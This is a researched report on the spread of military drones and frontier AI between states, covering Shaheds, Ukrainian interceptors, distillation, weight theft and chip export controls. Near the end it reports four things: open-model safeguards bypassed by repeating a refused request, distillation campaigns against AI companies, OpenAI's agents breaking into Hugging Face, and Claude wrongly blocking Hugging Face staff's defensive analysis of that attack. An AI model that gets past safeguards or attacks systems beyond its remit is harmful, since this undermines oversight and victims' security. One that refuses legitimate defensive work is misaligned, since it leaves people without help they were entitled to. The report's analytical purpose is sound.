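Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, examined what slows adoption in the world's richest armed forces, using autonomous drones as his case. He drew on his own service and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in the defence industry. The table gives an example of each bottleneck and how he expects a total war with an equal opponent to affect it.

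| Bottleneck | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Image-recognition models small enough for drones perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one drone | Much faster |
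| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to disappear |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Output rises, but missing parts and high labour costs remain |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013 and was cleared for operations in 2019 | Faster, with a minimum standard of safety |
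| Integration | Operators of larger army drones train for at least a year | Still difficult, however urgent |
| Human oversight | Pilots have waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals speed up, but commanders keep control |

The best-documented failure is the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental unit teamed helicopters with several kinds of drones, and its commander said this raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. From 2014 the Army tried to make such teams permanent using the Shadow, an ageing drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Helicopter crews were already too busy to deal with its faults, and some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war.

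The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025. Steckler's squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. He blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. So the Army had drones and helicopters for years, and evidence that they could work well together, but did not learn to use them that way.

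Money and orders from the top did not solve the problem either. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them a model costing about $100,000. Units received them without new doctrine for their use. A small company did better with an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The company's drone was flying in combat less than a year after it won its contract in 2025. It was simple and cheap, which suggests that the choice of technology can matter as much as the institution buying it.

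Software-only AI would avoid some of these bottlenecks because it needs no drone factory and is cheaper to test. Steckler still expects unreliable answers, shortages of computing power and mistrust among commanders to slow its adoption.

His forecast for a total war is a judgement, but some evidence supports it. Before the 2022 invasion, Ukraine took one to two years to approve unmanned systems. It has since cut that to as little as two weeks. Its leaders at first resisted cheap drones flown by pilots wearing video goggles, but accepted them when the alternative was losing more territory. Ukraine still relies on Chinese components, however. Urgency also has drawbacks. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was finished, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

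A war that does not threaten a country's survival may remove far fewer obstacles. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The vehicles arrived several years late, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died as a result.

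## Drones and military AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

The wars in Ukraine and Iran allow a test with much more precise dates, some exact to the day. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and a cease-fire took effect on 8 April, although American forces were attacking Iran again by July. Russia and Iran have both relied heavily on the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to a target and explodes. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* puts its cost at $20,000 to $50,000. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, according to RUSI's *Russia’s Iranian-Made UAVs*.

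### From Iran to Russia, Yemen and the United States

Iran unveiled the Shahed-136 at a military exercise in December 2021. Russian officials visited Iran to examine its drones in July 2022, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iranian UAVs in Ukraine* (2023). CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* dates the first shipment to mid-August and the first documented use to 13 September, when Ukrainian forces recovered a wreck. About two months later, Russia and Iran finalised a $1.75 billion deal for production in Russia. Conflict Armament Research (2023) examined two wrecks from July 2023 and concluded that Russia had by then started making and using its own version.

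| Step | Date | Time since Iran unveiled the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses Iranian-made drones | September 2022 | 9 months |
| Russia uses its own version | July 2023 | 19 months |
| The Houthis attack ships with it | By early 2024 | About 2 years |
| China displays a similar drone | 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| The United States uses its copy, LUCAS, in combat | February 2026 | 4 years 2 months |

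The starting date is slightly uncertain. The Defense Intelligence Agency thinks Iran had already used a Shahed-136 against a tanker in July 2021. If so, every lag would be five months longer. RUSI identifies the wreckage from that attack as the smaller Shahed-131, which first appeared in a 2019 attack on Saudi oil installations.

War hurried Russia's purchase of Shahed drones, since Russia had used up much of its stock of precision missiles in the first months of the invasion. But Iran sold the drone willingly and provided a licence, parts and technical help. The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had no such help, though the bomber was also far more complicated than a Shahed.

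The Houthis also got the drone from a friendly state. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported in August 2023 that Iran had supplied it and that the Houthis had displayed it but not yet used it in an attack. Their lag therefore reflects when they chose to use the drone rather than how long it took to reach Yemen.

The American case is the only one in the table that clearly involved reverse engineering an opponent's weapon, and it was the slowest. The engineering probably did not cause the delay. According to GeekWeek's *USA w atakach na Iran po raz pierwszy użyły dronów LUCAS*, the Arizona company SpektreWorks first built an imitation Shahed as a practice target, then turned it into a weapon, LUCAS. Tests began in July 2025, and American forces fired it at Iran seven months later. Slayton (2026), in *Iran strike marks first time US used new one-way attack drones*, attributes the American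 rush to adopt such drones partly to attacks in the Red Sea and on American bases in 2024. The United States already had expensive missiles that did the same job, so it had less reason than Russia to want a cheap drone.

A July 2026 headline described a new round of American strikes as the first with one-way drones. This conflicts with the February announcement by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The discrepancy may arise because the July strikes also used sea drones, which Prentis (2026), in *The American Shahed*, mentions alongside the aerial ones.

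Russia soon used the drone more intensively than Iran, which invented it. By Kyiv's count, Russia launched 19,000 long-range drones in the winter of 2025–26. Iran fired an estimated 4,000 one-way drones in under six weeks before the April cease-fire, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Russia's weekly rate was therefore roughly twice Iran's, although the Ukrainian figure comes from a country at war and covers several types of drone.

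Russia also kept changing the design in response to Ukrainian defences. Ukrainians found an improvised communications link on one drone in November 2023, and by June 2025 almost all of the drones carried a standard version. CSIS concludes that Russian factories now respond to combat within weeks. By then Russia was learning more from its own losses than from Iran, so these changes are examples of invention under pressure rather than diffusion. The improvements will be examples of diffusion too if they reach Iran or its allies.

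On 25 October 2026, Iran's army claimed to have shot down a LUCAS, an American copy of an Iranian drone, over the port of Bandar Abbas. State media published a photograph of what they said was the wreck. The United States had not confirmed the loss when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (2026) appeared. If the claim is true, Iranian engineers can now study the American copy.

### Where the Iranian design came from

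Iran may itself have copied the Shahed, but the evidence is unclear. CSIS describes the smaller Shahed-131 as a copy of Harpy, an Israeli drone built to attack radars, and the Shahed-136 as a larger version of it. Uzi Rubin, who wrote the RUSI analysis, calls the drone's origins "quite obscure". He points to a similar-looking Iranian drone that appeared in the Iranian press in 2014 and was not seen again.

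Another story, probably a confusion, traces the Shahed to the RQ-170, a secret American surveillance drone that Iran captured in 2011. Malmgren repeats it in *The future of war in Europe is already playing out in Iran*, along with a conjecture that Harpy's design reached Iran through China. Iran's copies of the RQ-170 are different and far more expensive aircraft that share the Shahed name, according to an article published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. The Harpy story is more plausible, but we can't tell from a similar shape whether Iran had a Harpy to take apart, stolen drawings or only photographs.

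CSIS and RUSI both trace the engines to British and German designs that Iranian engineers reverse-engineered. Rubin adds that hobbyists use the same kinds of engine, and that export restrictions don't cover these engines.

### Ukrainian expertise in the Gulf

Russia's attacks forced Ukraine to find cheap ways to stop Shaheds. It uses jamming, anti-aircraft guns and small interceptor drones, which cost about $1,000 to a few thousand dollars each. On 18 August 2025, just over six months before the Iran war, President Volodymyr Zelensky offered the interceptors to President Donald Trump at the White House. According to Axios' *U.S. dismissed Ukraine deal for anti-Iran drone tech last year* (2026), the Ukrainians showed a map of the Middle East, proposed drone defence centres in Turkey, Jordan and the Gulf states, and warned that Iran was improving the Shahed.

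A Ukrainian official told Axios that Trump asked his staff to work on the idea but they did nothing. An American official said that "somebody decided not to buy it", and that some in the administration saw Zelensky as a self-promoter. The White House called the officials' account inaccurate. Ukraine also wanted American investors to finance half of its potential production in return for a share of the output.

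Ukrainian teams arrived in the Gulf soon after Iran started firing Shaheds at American bases and the Gulf states hosting them. Livingstone (2026) reports in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* that the United States and its allies used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. The Straits Times' *US, Qatar discuss acquiring Ukraine drones to down Iran’s Shaheds, source says* reports that on 5 March, five days after the war began, Zelensky said Washington had asked for help. By 11 March, Ukrainian teams were working in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. By 20 March, Zelensky put the number of specialists in the region at 228, with teams in those three countries, Kuwait and Jordan (Military Times' *Ukraine deploys units to 5 Middle East countries to intercept drones* (2026)). Trump denied needing Ukraine's help to shoot down drones.

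The fighting mainly sped up the decision. American officials had known about the interceptors since August at the latest, and Ukraine was willing to sell. The experts could arrive within days only because friendly hosts wanted them there. Ukraine had gained its experience from four years of being bombed.

Buying and using the equipment took longer. Kyiv worried about its own defences, and Ukraine's security service warned the country's companies not to sell weapons to the Middle East without permission. A drone deal between Ukraine and the United States, worth up to $50 billion, was still unsigned on 20 March after a year of talks. The Emirates secured exclusive Gulf rights to interceptors from the Ukrainian company SkyFall. But Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reported in late April that there was a critical shortage of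 operators for the first interceptors delivered, and that they were not fully integrated with other defences.

*Мільярди на захист від дронів* (Шподарева, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, reports that governments announced or approved more than $5 billion in defence contracts in the Gulf between the start of the war and September 2026, but that some Gulf states were still studying Ukraine's system and considering Ukraine as a partner. If Washington had accepted the offer in August 2025, its forces would have had six months to train operators before the first attack. The war made the American government act sooner than it otherwise would have, but an ordinary peacetime purchase would have been faster still.

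Washington also had another source of similar technology. In the first week of the war, it announced plans to deploy Merops, an interceptor from companies backed by Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. Novinite's *Ukraine Offers Drone Interceptors to Gulf States as Cheaper Shield* (2026) lists Merops among the systems already operating in Ukraine. So some of what Ukraine had learned could have reached American forces through a private supplier, even while the governments disagreed.

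### Whether the AI spread too

The early Shahed followed a route that its operators set before launch and could not recognise a target, so a country that copied it did not acquire any AI. To tell whether military AI has spread, we have to look at the software separately from the aircraft.

Both wars have involved AI-assisted targeting, in which software picks out possible targets from images and other data. According to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. The deputy minister had an obvious interest in a high number, and the figure does not show how many of the flagged targets were real or how many Ukraine hit.

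The public evidence from Iran is even weaker. Malmgren claims that the United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly because of AI, and that American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. He runs an investment firm that backs Ukrainian defence companies, and he gives no source for the number. Officers who had spent months planning a campaign could have prepared a list of 1,000 targets without AI, so the number is weak evidence of what the software contributed, though it is compatible with an official's claim, cited by Steckler, that AI greatly sped up target processing.

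The American and Ukrainian targeting systems seem to have developed in parallel. Project Maven, the American programme for analysing drone video, was already running in 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion, so the United States did not get the basic idea from that war. American officers may since have learned from Ukraine how to use such software in combat, but there is no public evidence that either country took the other's code.

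The same uncertainty applies to drones that work together. By 2025, some Ukrainian units were using software that let one person choose a target while several drones coordinated the strike among themselves. *What is LUCAS?* (Mishra, 2026) reports that an American official described LUCAS as capable of "autonomous coordination" with people still involved in decisions. The descriptions are similar, but engineers in both countries could easily have had the same idea independently. The official was also describing what the drone can do, which does not show that it did so over Iran.

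AI is more likely to have crossed a border in the interceptors. According to Novinite, some Ukrainian models find their target by computer vision, while others need a remote operator. If the Gulf states received the first kind, they got military AI from Ukraine as part of a weapon. But, as with Brazil's dreadnoughts, buyers don't learn how to make or improve such software by using it. The early talks with Washington and Qatar also covered equipment that listens for approaching drones and disrupts their signals, which doesn't necessarily use AI.

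Russian soldiers pioneered drones that a pilot steers through a long fibre-optic cable, so they cannot be jammed. Both sides in Ukraine now use them widely, and RFE/RL reports that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, used them against Israel in 2026. This is one of the clearest recent transfers of technology to an armed group, and it did not involve AI. RFE/RL cites experts who credit Hezbollah's and the Houthis' drones to Iranian designs and know-how, lessons from Ukraine and commercial parts, mostly from China.

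### Commercial parts

Trade also supplied much of what Russia needed to make its own Shaheds. Those that Conflict Armament Research examined in 2023 contained parts from at least 22 companies in at least seven countries, including China, the United States and Switzerland (Euromaidan Press' *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones* (2023)). The reporting network OCCRP identified hundreds of components in a later version, only a few dozen of which were Russian (Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components*).

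Published percentages for the origin of Russian drone parts depend on what is counted. Ukrainian military intelligence says that American manufacturers made half the components in Russia's jet-powered version (DroneXL, 2026). Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Both could be right, because the first figure covers every component in a single model and the second covers only the critical electronics in all Russian drones. An American company's chip can also reach Russia through a Chinese dealer, so a study that counts manufacturers can get a different result from one that counts suppliers.

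According to CSIS, Russian factories replaced Iranian parts with Russian and Chinese ones as production grew. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s drone pipeline* (2026) notes that Russia still depends on Western and Chinese suppliers even though Iran gave it blueprints and assistance. Many of the parts they supply are ordinary commercial products. The war cut off much of Russia's legal trade with the West, but Russia could still buy from China, and Western parts kept arriving despite sanctions. Ukraine's drone makers also rely on Chinese components.

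AI hardware has reached Russia in the same way. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that an upgraded Shahed contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for running AI. Russia's Lancet attack drones also use Jetson modules to recognise targets. A small, widely sold computer is evidently hard to keep from an enemy, much harder than the thousands of specialised chips in a data centre.

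### What smaller wars do

In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars other than those between great powers add to the risk of catastrophe as AI improves. Their question covers civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a smaller state, such as Ukraine. They consider it "close to certain" that such wars speed the development and spread of military AI.

Their main evidence is cooperation among Russia, Iran, China and North Korea, which they describe as a learning community that shares battlefield lessons, develops weapons together and coordinates ways around sanctions. They write that lessons from Iranian drones in Ukraine improve weapons that later go to the Houthis and Hezbollah. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to the Russian drone factory at Alabuga. If the workers go, they could bring home tacit knowledge that blueprints leave out. But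 they would gain it as workers lent by a friendly government, unlike the weavers whom the Mongols deported.

Most of this evidence concerns drones, parts and labour. It supports the claim that these four countries learn from one another during a war, and the Lancet shows that Russia now fields AI. But the evidence does not show that Russia's target-recognition software has reached Iran or North Korea. The paper's judgement also covers development and diffusion together, and the evidence from Ukraine is considerably stronger for development. Kempkey and colleagues report that the war has cut the time needed to develop a weapon from years to months, which could be true even if no other country received the results.

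The evidence on armed groups has a similar gap. Mexican cartels carried out only 5 drone attacks in 2020, but 107 the next year and 233 the year after that. In the first six months of 2023 they carried out 260. In July 2025, news reports described a Ukrainian investigation into whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit of foreign volunteers, to learn to fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues note that most of the growth in attacks came before the alleged infiltration, and they do not attribute the growth to Ukraine. Ukraine also reportedly sent about 20 drone operators and 150 drones to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group. But the group had been making its own drones since 2019, and the help apparently played only a modest part in its success.

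They acknowledge that human skill, not AI, is what has moved to armed groups so far. They also warn that their probabilities describe the direction of an effect, not its size, so "close to certain" does not mean that smaller wars greatly speed the spread of military AI. They add that much of the current spending on autonomous weapons may have little to do with any particular war. Because they do not compare these wars with peacetime trade, their judgement supports only the weak form of the claim that war spreads technology.

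The forecasts for armed groups and smaller states depend on their getting AI capable enough to matter. A patron might supply it during a war, as Iran supplied the Houthis with Shahed drones. They could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone copy it, without being involved in a war.

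## How frontier AI capabilities pass between states today

A state that downloads an open-weight model gets only part of an advanced AI capability. It gets the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, but it still needs computing power to run them, skilled people, and data on its own problems, such as drone footage or intelligence reports. A state can also pay for access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, without getting the weights. Training a new frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, takes far more computing power and data, and people who know how to do it.

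States can get these things from one another through seven main channels.

| Channel | What passes | Commerce or rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods | Open exchange, which rivalry discourages |
| Movement of researchers | Tacit knowledge | Mostly commerce, since companies hire them |
| Open-weight models | The weights | Mostly commerce, although the developer gives the weights away |
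| Paid access | Use of a model, which the seller can withdraw | Commerce |
| Distillation | Some of a model's skills | Both |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Rivalry |
| Chips | Computing power | Sales are commerce, and smuggling is commerce that rivalry has made illegal |

### Published research and researchers

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers in China could read the paper as soon as those in California. American companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, partly because of competition.

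Secrecy doesn't necessarily delay a capable rival for long. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. Until then, according to Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, most analysts of military AI thought China trailed the United States by several years.

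A paper rarely contains everything a company needs to repeat a large training run, and much of what it leaves out is tacit knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. This is weak evidence of transfer, because it shows where people studied, not what they later taught a new employer. But it suggests that China now depends less on luring people home from American companies.

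### How far open-weight models trail

Most Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their best models, so any other state can download the whole model on the day it is released. Open models take time to catch up with closed ones, and in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag at four months on average.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest score so far and calculated

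lag = today's date - last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better

To decide what counts as "clearly better", Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, which is a generous test. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to score higher in the main estimate, the lag rose to six months.

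In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured the gap only in cybersecurity. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need an expert. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the short tasks, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the networks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks.

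The table includes these results and some later ones.

| Test | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best open models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Open models | About 7 months |
| Cyber benchmarks, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
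| Dozens of tests, late 2026 (80,000 Hours) | Best Chinese models | 6.5 months |

The first two figures agree partly by accident, because the two organisations count differently. Suppose a closed model released in January leads until a better one overtakes it in May, and an open model matches the January model in September. AISI compares release dates, so it would report a lag of eight months. Epoch AI counts from the last day the older model led, so it would report about four. But Epoch AI also averages over every day, including the weeks spent waiting for the next open model, which raises its figure.

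It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models from most of 2025. Epoch AI's general figure has risen slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The October cyber result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is at the upper end of AISI's range.

All of these figures probably make open models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. This correction may be too large, because people who run private tests often rent Chinese models from outside companies that may run them badly. Epoch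 AI also points out that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons.

A lag of a few months can also leave a large gap in ability when the leaders improve in jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model did better than GLM-5.2 but still finished far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

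### Why a benchmark lag is not a military lag

A benchmark measures what a model can do when tested, but an armed force that downloads it still has to connect it to its own data, test it and train people to use it, which took years for most of the military technologies discussed earlier. AISI's simulated networks also have no defenders who respond to an attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a real opponent. A follower's military lag could therefore be much longer than six months.

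The lag could also be shorter, because an army does not always need the best model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with a model half a year behind can do a lot of damage if the defenders are even slower.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but a state may accept that because it could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

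### Paid access and use by country

Paid access lets a state use a model without learning how to make one, and it has brought AI to more people than any other channel. ChatGPT went on sale worldwide within months of its launch in November 2022. According to 80,000 Hours, by late 2026 it had more than twice as many weekly users as the chatbot from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had monthly users. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, so ChatGPT must have more than about 760 million weekly users.

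Generative AI reached most countries at almost the same time, but use varies widely. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for other recent technologies. Microsoft estimated, mainly from data on its own products, that about one person in six worldwide was using generative AI in the second half of 2025, including about 25 percent of working-age people in richer countries and 14 percent in poorer ones. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 64 percent, while the United States had only 28 percent, even though American companies make most of the leading models. Microsoft has to guess at use on devices it can't see, particularly in China, so the ranking is more reliable for some countries than for others.

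Rivalry limits this trade. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve customers in China, and they can cut off any other customer. A ministry that relies on a foreign model could therefore suddenly lose access, as Iran lost its supply of F-14 parts, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A company can also ask a competitor's model many questions and train on the answers, although the competitor's terms usually forbid this. Distilling a competitor's model is therefore partly commerce, because it can start with an ordinary subscription, and partly rivalry.

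Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A model trained this way acquires selected skills but not everything the original model can do, and its developer still needs advanced chips. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work, much as espionage displaced East Germany's own research.

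American companies describe much larger campaigns. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

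The accusers have commercial or political reasons to stress the problem, and outsiders can't check their account records. Moonshot has denied building its models this way. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, though they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The Straits Times quotes an American official's view that it is the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

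New defences may help to show whether distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close. If it is, those models should start to fall further behind as the defences spread. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test of attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially valuable for training. The attempts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against a newer version. But one company's defences may send distillers to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats claims from anonymous sources that the two Chinese companies turned to distilling OpenAI's models after Anthropic tightened its protection,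 though it stresses that nobody has published evidence for the claims.

### Theft of weights

Stealing a model's weights would be the most complete transfer, because a copy works as well as the original on suitable computers. Tupolev's engineers, by contrast, needed years to learn how to make the parts of the B-29. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Weights also spread quickly once shared. In 2023, somebody posted those of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

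There is very little public evidence that any state has stolen a frontier model. In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both companies, says he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are inside them, but the article gives no evidence for this. In the best-documented recent case, an American jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing files on AI chips and supercomputers, rather than model weights, to benefit China. The lack of known model thefts isn't very reassuring, since a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

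How much a state would gain by stealing an AI model depends on what it could get legally. Any state can download an open model that trails the best released models by roughly four to eight months, so stealing one of the best released models would save it about that much time. Stealing a much stronger model that the developer hadn't released would save more. The state wouldn't necessarily learn how to train the next model, and it would need plenty of chips to run the stolen one for more than a few users.

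### Chips and export controls

Governments have tried harder to control chips than any other part of an AI capability, because a state can't download them and few companies can make the best ones. In October 2022, the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, designed the H800 to fall just within the limits and sold it in China until the United States tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek said it had used only about 2,000 chips, at a cost of $6 million, for the model behind its breakthrough. Project Ploughshares notes that these were H800s, that DeepSeek also had older Nvidia chips bought before the controls, and that the $6 million left out the cost of buying chips and paying researchers.

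The 2023 rules also covered chips sent to other countries for a company headquartered in China, but left unclear whether they applied to renting access to chips. Earlier official guidance had suggested that renting was not covered. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government had reasoned that a company selling computing power sends its customer no goods, software or technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of American AI chips, as data centres there rented out computing power to Chinese companies.

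Some chips may have reached Chinese companies more directly. On 31 May 2026, the American government confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences too. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which these subsidiaries might have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence, though officials dispute that it existed. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* reports allegations that intermediaries smuggled servers worth $2.5 billion into China.

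The U.S. government has also been divided over how much to restrict. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs the export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales of the H200 chip faster. In November 2026 President Trump defended selling China the less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

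He was speaking on the day his administration released a rule to limit the renting of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending such chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, which is about what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide and well under half of what DeepSeek said it had used. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

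Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so nobody can yet say how well the rule works. The government will decide applications case by case and may approve many. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule abolished a control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The government had never enforced that control, so abolishing it changes little in practice, but it leaves companies mostly responsible for protecting their own closed weights.

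So far, the controls seem to have limited China's computing power more than they have delayed its best models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. One reason is that a follower can reach a given score with much less computing power than the leader used. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computation to train as GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Distillation, better methods and a focus on public benchmarks could all have helped Kimi K2.5 reach its score with less computation.

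The small lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Chinese companies might have caught up or taken the lead if they had been able to buy chips freely. Computing power also determines how many people can use a model and how many experiments its developer can run. A country short of chips may therefore match a rival's benchmark scores and still use AI much less.

### Limits on access to the strongest models

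Developers also hold some capabilities back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. In September OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. These limits affect friendly countries as well as rivals, since a company or ministry abroad may have to wait for access.

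Such limits work only until somebody releases an equally good open model. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and on current measurements that lag is four to seven months. AISI found that the safeguards on the open models it tested did little to stop it. Repeating a refused request a few times was enough to get past those on DeepSeek's model. A White House scheme for voluntary review covers the cyber risks of certain closed models but reportedly excludes open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

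Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, could shorten the preparation time. OpenAI warns that the student may learn skills useful for cyberattacks from the teacher's harmless answers about programming and defence, without acquiring its safeguards. Stopping a model from answering dangerous questions may therefore not be enough to keep those skills from spreading.

Restrictions can also obstruct the people they are meant to protect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to analyse the attack, but Claude's safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The staff switched to open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 from China.

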